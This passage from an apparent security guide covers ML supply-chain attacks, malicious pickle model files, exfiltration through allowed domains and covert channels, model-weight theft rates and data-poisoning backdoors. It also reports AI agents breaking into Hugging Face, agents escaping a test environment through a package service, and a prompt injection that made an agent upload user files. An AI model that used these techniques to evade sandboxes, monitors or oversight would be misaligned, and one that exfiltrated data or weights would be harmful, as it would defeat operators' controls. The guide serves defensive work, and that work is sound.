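An engineer with an accurate graph could probably have found much of this path beforehand. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides the attack into seven steps and finds a long-established technique behind each. But the graph has to be based on the permissions the systems actually grant. A diagram of the intended design would have left out the connector's administrative rights, because they came from a mistake.

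Unlikely routes belong in the graph too. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that agents bring "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test". A team that leaves out a route because a human attacker would need days to find it may underestimate how far the job can reach.

### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face closed the entry routes, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also added stricter admission controls, which determine what can run on a cluster and can reject privileged pods. According to noze, the company also blocked pods across the cluster from reaching the metadata service.

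Hugging Face also changed its alerting. Anzenna says that the monitoring system had connected the signs of an attack but had not rated the alert serious enough to call anyone. The agents had done most of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face now aims to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

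## Malicious packages and model files: recorded attacks replayed

The agents that broke into Hugging Face got in through datasets. Other attackers have reached AI developers through software packages. The maintainers of several of those packages have published enough detail about the attacks to replay them against a manifest.

The test case is the enrich job, which has inputs pinned by hash, no network, no credentials and one label file as output. Nobody has run this malware against such a job, so every statement below about what a manifest would have stopped or missed is a judgement based on what the code did on real machines.

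### A false PyTorch dependency, December 2022

PyTorch's developers publish a test version, the nightly build, every day. In 2022 it depended on a package named torchtriton, which they kept on their own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and the installer pip installed the PyPI copy instead. The developers warned everyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December.

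The malicious code ran when a program imported the package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. It collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, each smaller than 100 kilobytes. It sent all of this out in encrypted DNS queries, the name lookups that firewalls often let through. The home directory files could total about 100 MB at most, which would take less than two hours to send at the lookup rate assumed earlier for the enrich job.

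The uploader later claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). Victims couldn't verify the deletion, so they still had to replace their keys.

In the enrich job, this code would have found an empty home directory and no secrets. Its DNS queries would also have failed, because the job has no network connection. Filtering on the team's own DNS resolver might not have been enough, because the malware was set to use its own DNS server. A hash recorded before 25 December would have kept the malicious package out. But people install nightly builds to get the newest version, and a dependency resolver that ran during those five days would have recorded the malicious package's hash. The manifest also would not have protected any developer who tried the nightly build on a laptop.

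In May 2026, three malicious releases of the JavaScript package node-ipc sent out stolen credentials by web request and DNS. The Hacker News' *Stealer Backdoor Found in 3 Node-IPC Versions Targeting Developer Secrets* (2026) explains that the DNS queries went directly to the attackers' server, so they never appeared in the logs of a company's resolver. One of the releases did nothing unless the path of the main program matched a hash stored in the malware, so a team that tested it in a sandbox before approving it would have seen nothing wrong.

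### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

Trivy scans software for known vulnerabilities, and many teams run it automatically before each release. Akamai (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP stole an access token by exploiting a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project. Three weeks later, on 19 March, the group used the token to push malicious code to 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) gives the count as 75 of 76 tags and adds that the group also published a poisoned release of the scanner, version 0.69.4. A pipeline that requested an older version of the component by its tag could still get the malicious code, because a tag is a name that can be reassigned to different code.

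The malicious code ran whenever a pipeline started a scan, and it stole the credentials that the scan could access. One of the victims was LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a single interface to many model providers. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three causes: every step of the release pipeline shared one environment, the publishing credentials were in environment variables, and the pipeline didn't pin its version of Trivy. The scanner only needed to read LiteLLM's code, but this setup let it read the publishing credentials too.

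On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, without changing the project's source code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions were available for about 40 minutes. Malware in both versions collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted the data and sent it in a web request to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's but belonged to someone else.

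ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 also installed a `.pth` file. Python reads these files every time it starts, mainly to learn where to look for packages, and it executes any line in them that begins with `import`. The malware in 1.82.8 therefore ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. If a team had installed that version in an image shared by several jobs, every Python job that used the image would have run the malware.

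The `.pth` file also exposed the attack. Each Python process the malware started read the same file and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a developer whose machine froze traced the problem to the file, and his company reported it to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes that the owner's GitHub account then closed the public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. Without the bug that exhausted the machine's memory, the malicious versions might have stayed on PyPI much longer.

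The March attack did serious damage in forty minutes. In August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters by starting a privileged pod on every node. On 27 March the attackers apparently used stolen credentials again, to publish a malicious version of a package from the communications company Telnyx.

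A manifest could have broken this chain inside LiteLLM's pipeline. The scan job needed the source code and a copy of the vulnerability database, which a trusted process could have staged. It didn't need publishing credentials or network access. The malicious scanner would still have run, but it would probably have had nothing useful to steal. LiteLLM's managers reached a similar conclusion and began moving unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing into four separate environments.

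Pinned dependencies protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image. A confined job that installed version 1.82.8 would have had no credentials to steal and no way to send the documents out.

Sandboxing would have given less protection to teams that run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that holds the keys for several model providers and forwards requests to them. Such a gateway is a broker, so it needs both the keys and a network connection. Rules that allowed only the providers' addresses would have blocked the upload to the lookalike domain, but the malware could still have read the keys and used them from inside the gateway.

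### A signed malicious release, October 2026

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM published another malicious version, 1.107.0. This time its own release pipeline built and signed the package.

The company had tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images, immutable Docker tags, a private release repository and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. Earlier that week the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could send customers daily fixes.

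LiteLLM's first updates suggested that the attackers had found access tokens in the logs of an exposed server. LiteLLM later said parts of those updates were inaccurate or incomplete. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the final analysis, which begins in May with a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed the exposed keys and marked them for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

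On 10 October the attackers used that key to enter the platform, where they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The platform used the token to propose code changes, but it gave access to every repository. The attackers used it to steal the tokens of two engineers. They then switched off the protection on the release code and redirected the build to a copy of the project whose address differed by one hyphen. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

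The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the bad Docker images were available for up to two and a half hours. Several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started, this time through three startup files, so even running pip to check for the bad version would have set it off.

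The malware took cloud credentials, browser logins, the login files of AI coding tools and the provider keys stored in LiteLLM's own database. It encrypted them and sent them to another lookalike address. A separate program checked GitHub every hour for instructions and downloaded more code from an outside server. About four and a half hours after the release, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use.

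Wiz put the number of downloads of the malicious version at about 49,000. LiteLLM normally receives about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 in the same period, so only about a fifth of the expected downloads were of the malicious version. Presumably many of the others were pinned to an older version. This is a crude estimate, since downloads don't arrive at a steady rate and many come from automated mirrors, but it suggests that version pins protected a lot of users.

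A confined enrich job would have had much the same outcome as in March, provided its manifest identified the image by hash. Users of the official image had been safe in March, but many were not in October because the attackers had moved the Docker tags `latest` and `main-stable` to the bad image. Checking the signature wouldn't have helped, because the bad image carried LiteLLM's own signature.

A manifest for LiteLLM's release job would probably not have stopped the attack, because someone with the owner's access can rewrite both the release process and any manifest stored beside it. The attack also doesn't fit the usual assumption that an attacker starts with control of one component. Narrower credentials could have helped earlier. If the agent platform had held a token that could only propose changes to one repository, instead of a master key, the leak would have given the attacker far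 less access.

### Tensorlake and code that runs at installation

Tensorlake provides sandboxes for AI agents and the code they write. In October 2026 attackers compromised the JavaScript package that developers install to use the service. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), somebody pushed the first malicious change to the project's main branch on 7 October under a maintainer's name. The project's own release process published version 0.5.144 a day later.

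The package contained a *preinstall hook*, a command that the package manager npm runs before it installs a package. Installing the package was enough to run the malware, even if the developer never imported it. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out that this happened outside Tensorlake's sandboxes, which isolate the agents and generated code that run later. Installation takes place on laptops, application servers and build machines, so the sandboxes had not failed.

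The malware collected npm and GitHub tokens, cloud and Kubernetes credentials, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI coding tools. It looked up its server's address in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, which let the attackers change servers without publishing a new version. If that failed, it could encrypt the stolen data and upload it to a public GitHub repository.

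Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 in 11 minutes, so the release may have had few direct victims. But the malware was a worm that used any publishing rights it found to release infected versions of the victim's own packages, with provenance records.

If the enrich job's image had included this package, the hook would have run before the job started, on the machine that built the image and with all of that machine's credentials and connections. A manifest that took effect only when the job started could not have stopped it.

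### Limits on installation, laptops and release systems

The remedy for this gap is to make installation a job with its own manifest, in the same illustrative format as before:

```yaml
job: install
image: package-installer@sha256:5e2b…
inputs:
  - name: fetched-packages-2026-10-08
    sha256: b83d…
output:
  path: /out/packages
  max_size: 8 GB
network: none
credentials: none
```

A separate fetcher downloads the packages without running them. Tensorlake's hook would still have run in this job, but it would have found no tokens and had no connection to its server. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the same family of malware infected packages from the AI company Mistral AI in May 2026, and that its hook had to download a JavaScript runtime called Bun before it could do anything else. That download would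 have failed in this job because there is no network.

The hook could still alter other packages in the output folder, for instance by adding a `.pth` file that runs in every later Python job, so those jobs need manifests too.

Turning off installation hooks, which npm allows, is simpler, but it breaks some legitimate packages and doesn't stop every attack. The node-ipc malware used no hooks and ran when a program loaded the package, and the later LiteLLM versions ran when Python started.

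LiteLLM's maintainers also planned a waiting period before adopting new versions. A one-week wait would probably have kept out the fake torchtriton, all three LiteLLM releases and the Tensorlake package, because someone noticed each of them within a week of its release. Security fixes would also arrive a week late unless the team made exceptions. A waiting period would not have helped much against Trivy's altered tags, because they replaced versions that were already old. It also depends on someone else finding the malware in the meantime, which is less likely if the code activates only on the target's machine.

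#### Developer laptops

Engineers try out packages on their laptops before anyone writes a manifest. A laptop may hold SSH keys, browser sessions and publishing tokens, so it can be more useful to an attacker than the training job.

A full manifest for a laptop isn't realistic, because exploratory work changes from hour to hour. A reasonable compromise is to install and run unfamiliar packages in a virtual machine that contains only the project folder. Publishing credentials should be stored elsewhere.

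Malware could still escape the virtual machine through the project folder. The Tensorlake malware added settings to the projects it could reach so that it would run again when someone opened them in the coding tools Claude Code or VS Code. If an engineer opened an infected folder outside the virtual machine, the malware could run there, so reviewers should treat these settings files as code.

The malware on an infected laptop could also keep checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and revoking the token could trigger code intended to wipe the user's home directory. Mishcon de Reya advises removing the malware before revoking the credentials.

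#### Release systems

An attacker who can publish a popular package can reach everyone who installs it, so a release system should have tighter limits than an ordinary job. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The attackers submitted a proposed change, which started an automated job with permission to write to the project's build cache. They put malicious code in the cache. Eight hours later, the normal release job loaded the code, which took a token from the machine's memory and exchanged it for the right to publish.

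A graph of the project's jobs would have shown that strangers could alter the cache that the release job read. Separate manifests would probably have stopped this attack by giving the job that tests outside contributions its own cache.

Short-lived credentials did not stop the worm, because the malicious code was running when the release job was entitled to one. Provenance records didn't help either, because the infected packages carried valid records at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for build security. The security company StepSecurity called this the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid records.

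A publishing job can avoid most of these problems if it runs no outside code. A build job without credentials produces the package, and the publishing job uploads the file that matches the approved hash. A malicious build tool could still corrupt the package before anyone computes that hash.

### Model files that execute code

Many model files can run code, much as an installation hook does. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments stored in the file. The format allows this so that programmers can control how Python rebuilds objects from classes they define.

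An attacker can use the same instructions to import `os.system`, a function that runs operating-system commands, and call it with any command. Python executes the command while reading the file. The rest of the file can then load a working classifier, so the engineer may notice nothing unusual.

*PickleBall*, by Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025), found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. The paper also presents a safer loader, which analyses a machine-learning library's source code to work out which functions its legitimate models need, then blocks everything else when someone opens a model. In tests, it rejected every malicious model in the researchers' collection and correctly loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. A team that adopted it would need another way to load about one legitimate model in five.

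PyTorch has a simpler restriction, which has been the default since version 2.6. Its loader rebuilds only numerical arrays and a short list of other permitted types. In earlier versions, a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a specially made file run code even with the restriction on.

Scanners instead read the instructions in a pickle file without executing them and look for dangerous functions. *The Art of Hide and Seek*, by Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), identified 22 ways in which five AI frameworks load pickle files, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. It also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, 89% of which got past even the best scanner. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe. Scanners are still worth using because they take little effort to run and catch careless attackers.

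A safetensors file contains a description of each array followed by the numbers, so it has no instructions to execute. This makes it the safer choice whenever a team can use it. But a model usually comes with configuration files and sometimes with its own Python code, and attackers can use those instead, as flaws in libraries built on Hydra showed.

A sandbox restricts malicious code even if no scanner detects it. If the enrich job's classifier were an undetected malicious pickle file, its code would be under the same limits as the malicious parser, but it could still falsify the scores.

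These defences work well together. A team that needs an old pickle model can open it once in a confined job, as it would a dataset loader, and save the weights as safetensors. Engineers should do this before they try the model on a laptop, where opening the original would expose everything on the machine.

### The attacks compared

The last two columns are judgements about what would have happened if the job that ran the component had used a manifest like the enrich job's. For Trivy, that was the scan job in LiteLLM's pipeline.

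| Attack | When the code ran | How the data left | How long it was available | What a manifest would have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False torchtriton, 2022 | On import | DNS queries | About 5 days | Theft of keys and files | Nightly builds on laptops |
| Trivy, March 2026 | When a scan started | Upload to attackers' servers | From 19 March | Theft of LiteLLM's publishing credentials | False scan results |
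| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | On import of the proxy server | Web request to a lookalike domain | About 40 minutes | Theft and spread from confined jobs | Misuse of keys inside a gateway |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Whenever Python started | Same as 1.82.7 | About 40 minutes | Same as 1.82.7 | Any Python program outside a sandbox |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Whenever Python started | Web request to another lookalike domain | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Theft from confined jobs, and the hourly download of new code | The takeover of the release system |
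| Tensorlake 0.5.144 | During installation | Attackers' server, or a public GitHub repository | Detected after about 11 minutes | Nothing, unless installation had its own manifest | Theft from laptops and build machines |

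## Permitted connections as ways in and out

The enrich job has no network connection, which would have kept its data safe from most of these attacks, but other jobs need one. Suppose the report job publishes its summary in the team's GitHub repository, so its manifest allows connections to github.com and nowhere else. A malicious plotting package in that job can't contact the attacker's server, but it can carry a credential for the attacker's GitHub account and upload whatever the job can read to a repository there. A rule that checks only addresses permits this upload because it goes to github.com, as the team's does. Removing the job's own credentials doesn't prevent the upload either, because the package uses the attacker's.

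Security researchers have shown that attackers can use permitted connections to take data from AI agents. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that by default could connect only to certain domains, including Anthropic's own service. Researchers at Prompt Armor got the agent to upload a user's files to that service under an attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them later. SecurityWeek reported a similar attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger.

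Attacks can also come in through permitted sites. The agents that broke into Hugging Face sent commands to a worker through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that a web page or a package's readme can contain hidden instructions, which an AI agent may follow.

### What a list of domains checks

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the network filter in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, allows or blocks requests based on the hostname and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data out. The filter may also miss *domain fronting*, in which the unencrypted part of a request names a permitted site and the encrypted part names a different one.

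By default, commands in this sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. If a user allows connections to even one code host, a command could upload those secrets there, unless the user also blocks access to the folders that hold them.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has internet access off by default. Its preset list for fetching software packages contains about 70 domains, including github.com, azure.com and google.com. The list saves engineers a lot of trial and error, but many of those sites let strangers create accounts and upload files.

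### Narrowing a connection to its purpose

The report job needs to add one file to one repository. In the same illustrative format as before, its manifest could say so:

```yaml
job: report
network: none
broker:
  service: github.com
  repository: our-team/release-summaries
  branch: summary-2026-10-05
  action: add one file
  max_size: 1 MB
```

The job sends its summary to the broker, which checks the size, adds the team's token and uploads it. The job never specifies an account, so the package can't choose a different one.

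Cloud storage can be tied to a fixed account without a custom broker. AWS's *Preventing data exfiltration in a private VPC* deals with users who copy data from a secure storage bucket into their own. The remedy is to send storage traffic through a private endpoint, where the owner can attach a policy requiring that the storage belong to the owner's organization. The policy applies to every request through the endpoint, including one made with the attacker's key. AWS also offers service control policies, but these restrict the organization's own accounts and so wouldn't stop a request made with an outsider's key. The endpoint policy is fairly coarse, since it allows buckets that belong to any other team in the company.

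A job that only downloads can be limited to read-only requests. Codex has an option that permits GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web request types meant for reading, and blocks those that normally carry uploads. A read request can still carry data out in its URL. This poses little risk on GitHub, because an outside attacker can't see GitHub's logs. The risk is greater if a rule for azure.com also covers its subdomains, because Microsoft assigns some of them to customers' servers. An attacker who rents such a server can read every request it receives.

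The limit on request types can also break legitimate work. Git normally uses a POST request, one of the blocked types, even to download a repository. A more precise check would recognise Git's requests and allow downloads but not uploads. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this, so engineers have to install its certificate in the job.

If a job needs a credential, the credential should work only for that job. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds a limited credential, which a proxy outside the sandbox exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. Anthropic says that the agent can push changes only to its current branch. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while setup scripts install packages, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent but not from the packages.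 The setup scripts have full internet access, so an installation hook like Tensorlake's could read the secrets and send them out.

### Confused deputies

A broker has permissions that the job lacks, and a hostile job may be able to make it misuse them. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own folder, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to the folder, and the system had no indication that the compiler was acting for the user this time.

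Hardy rejected the obvious fix, having the compiler refuse certain file names, because the folder held other sensitive files and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's engineers instead let programs state which of two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

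The labelling broker described earlier could make the same mistake as the compiler. If it looked up document identifiers in the whole data store, a malicious parser could send it the identifiers of another team's private documents, and the broker would pass their text to the labelling provider. The broker prevents this by accepting only documents among the job's declared inputs. It must get the calling job's identity from the scheduler, because a hostile job could give a false name. A collector that follows a symbolic link to a password file is also a confused deputy.

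Hardy wanted to build whole systems on capabilities and warned that adding them to older mechanisms could combine the disadvantages of both. Few teams can rebuild their cloud platform around capabilities, but a team can get much of the benefit by giving the broker a separate storage credential for each job instead of one credential for everything. A confused broker can then misuse only the access that job's manifest allows.

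### Package mirrors and build caches

Many companies run a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages so that jobs don't have to contact the internet. The mirror itself usually has an internet connection, and every job that installs software can reach the mirror. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package service that OpenAI allowed inside its test environment.

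In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) gave the rule that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must be confined too. A package mirror is a large piece of software that handles requests from hostile code, so confining it is safer than trusting it. The mirror can run without an outside connection and serve packages from a read-only store, while a separate fetcher that jobs can't contact adds new packages to the store. Engineers then have to wait for packages that nobody has fetched yet.

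Shared build caches carry more risk because some jobs have to write to them. In the attack on TanStack's packages, for example, an outside attacker poisoned a cache through a pull request. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* adds that the attacker reset the pull request to show no changes and deleted the branch, but the poisoned cache remained. The attacker also stored a stolen GitHub token in a commit on their own fork, so the code host was also a way out.

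In June 2026 GitHub restricted the ability of less trusted automated jobs to change a cache they share with other jobs. It is also testing a firewall that so far records these jobs' outgoing traffic but doesn't block it.

A job can check cached package downloads against the hashes in its lockfile. Cached build results are harder to check, because a job that skips the build has no correct result to compare them with. It relies on whichever job wrote the entry. A team should therefore keep a separate cache for release and training jobs and allow only jobs running reviewed code to write to it.

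Even a mirror that no job can write to may carry messages between jobs. If it fetches packages on request and keeps copies, one job can request certain obscure packages and another can tell which ones were requested by how quickly they download. With 1,000 such packages, the first job can pass on 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for an access key. A mirror that never fetches on request doesn't have this problem.

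### Signals in timing, resource use and output

Lampson called the task of confining a borrowed program the *confinement problem*. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* use something that one program can change and another can read, such as a file or a lock on a file. The mirror's stored copies are an example.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for a service, which its owner has to see and which could have a message encoded in the amounts.
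- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. A program can vary how hard it uses the processor or the disk, and another program on the same machine can measure the effect.

The enrich job can leak information through its running time. If the job may run for up to three hours and an outsider can see the second at which it finishes, the parser can choose among 10,800 finishing times. That conveys about 13 bits a day, so sending a 256-bit key would take 20 days.

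Lampson proposed that the caller decide in advance what an observer will see and that the system enforce that decision, slowing the program down if necessary. For example, the scheduler could release every enrich result exactly three hours after the start, which would close the timing channel but delay the filter job on most days. Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as a less burdensome alternative for callers who can tolerate some leakage. In a 1975 paper quoted in Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner concluded that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels carried an "unreasonable performance penalty". For most jobs, closing a channel that leaks 13 bits a day isn't worth the trouble, particularly if the job holds no keys.

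The label file can hide much more data. The parser could hide one bit in the last digit of each score without noticeably changing the score. A million labels would hold 125 kilobytes, enough for a dozen 10-kilobyte credential files. Rounding the scores to two decimal places makes this harder, because the parser must then change a score by at least 0.01 to hide anything.

However, a leak through an output matters only if the attacker can read that output. The labels stay in the team's storage, where an outsider can't see them. They become a way out if the team publishes its dataset with the scores included, or if a compromised job with a network connection reads them later. The report job's summary deserves more care if it goes to a public repository, because the broker would also deliver any message hidden in it.

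### What a rate limit protects

Teams can also limit how fast data leaves. The time needed to steal data is its size in bits divided by the permitted rate in bits per second. A 140-gigabyte model is 1.12 trillion bits, and a 10-kilobyte credential file is 80,000 bits.

| Outgoing rate | 140 GB model | 10 KB credential file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | Under 2 minutes | 8 millionths of a second |
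| 1 megabit a second | About 13 days | 0.08 seconds |
| 1 kilobit a second | About 35 years | 80 seconds |

At 1 megabit a second, stealing the model's weights takes nearly two weeks, so someone has time to notice, but a secret can leave in 0.08 seconds, before anyone can react. Rate limits therefore protect weights far better than they protect secrets. The best way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the job.

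Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 and called them preliminary. It expects to eventually set them so low that a thief would find it very hard to copy a model before being detected, even after compromising many of Anthropic's systems.

The limit has to cover a job's total traffic. If each of the training job's 64 machines may send 1 megabit a second to the outside, together they can send out the model in about five hours.

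A thief could also shorten the 13 days by compressing the model so heavily that it runs badly at first, then repairing it later with further training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes models 16 to 100 times smaller, which would cut the time to about 3 to 19 hours.

The evidence is stronger for the lower end of that range. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then retrained, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 on a general knowledge test. A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at 1.52 bits, though it got much less retraining. Claims of compression beyond 100 times are based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model match the originals, and the researchers did not fully test that model's performance. A cautious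 team should still plan for hours instead of days.

A thief who has taken over a server that answers users can also hide the model's weights in the answers. Brown and colleagues model an attacker with 200,000 fake accounts who hides data in a tenth of the text that each account receives. They estimate that the thief would need 6,000 days to extract an uncompressed model the size of GPT-4, and about 188 days if it were compressed to one thirty-second of its size. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, this compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from about 0.25% to 83%. The calculation assumes that sending more data each day doesn't make the thief easier to detect, which is doubtful.

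The operator can check the answers by recomputing them on a trusted server with the same random seed. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used this method to reduce the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to under 0.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model, which would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200. The share can't reach zero because the rounding differences that make GPU jobs non-deterministic also cause honest servers to sometimes choose different words. A patient thief can hide data in those variations in wording. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak evidence over many answers to catch such a thief, while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. That limit holds only if honest traffic keeps behaving as it did when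 the operator calibrated the detector. These checks do little to protect secrets, because a 10-kilobyte file fits easily in half a percent of a busy server's traffic.

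## Tampering within the permitted outputs

A malicious parser can give excellent scores to an attacker's documents without violating the enrich job's manifest. A stronger sandbox wouldn't help, because a sandbox can't check whether the scores are correct. Training and evaluation jobs have the same weakness.

| Job | What a compromised component can do within its manifest | Checks that might catch it |
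|---|---|---|
| Enrich | Raise or lower the scores of chosen documents | People review a sample; the team repeats the job with a different parser |
| Train | Change the loss, the random numbers or the weights | The team repeats part of the run with different software |
| Evaluate | Write false scores | A separate program rescores the saved answers |

How well these checks work depends largely on whether anyone can recognise a wrong output. People can recognise a false test score because it contradicts a known answer, but a document that carries a backdoor may look ordinary, and nobody knows in advance what weights correct training should produce.

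### How many bad documents a backdoor needs

If the parser changes a few labels among millions, people are less likely to notice than if it changes many. So it matters how many documents the attacker has to get past the filter job.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest experiment on this question to that date. Researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest of these received over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion parameters and were trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter.

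The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

To measure this, the researchers compared each model's *perplexity*, a score for how unpredictable its text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

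The number of bad documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers taught an existing model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests.

Gibberish is a mild harm, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without training the models further. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. A compromised enrich job makes it easier to get documents into the training set, which Anthropic described as an attacker's main difficulty.

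A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used three rounds of clean training to turn them into agents that run terminal commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's script.

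The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text. The largest model produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of Unicode characters. The success rate rose with model size for both triggers.

However, this attack used far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with 0.0005% of their text, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When they used only 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. The 1.4% figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single run, and another run with 20 times as many bad documents produced a rate of only 0.8%. On this evidence, 250 documents are enough for a crude backdoor, but a reliable harmful one may take many more.

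Results differ on whether later clean training removes the poison. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse requests created a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, but a later round of clean training on human preferences disabled it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether planted comments could make models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%.

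That trend is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found, perhaps because a mild preference is easier to overwrite than a fixed response to a trigger. A team can't rely on later training to undo the effects of a compromised enrich job.

### Reviewing a random sample

The simplest check is for people to read some of the documents the filter kept. Suppose the filter kept 10 million documents, 250 of which are bad, and reviewers read *n* documents chosen at random. The chance that they miss every bad document is about (1 − *n*/10,000,000)^250. If they read 10,000 documents, this is 0.999^250, or 78%, so they have only a 22% chance of finding at least one bad document.

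To find one 95% of the time, they would have to read about 120,000. At a minute each, that is 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad document they read. If they recognise only some, their chances are much worse:

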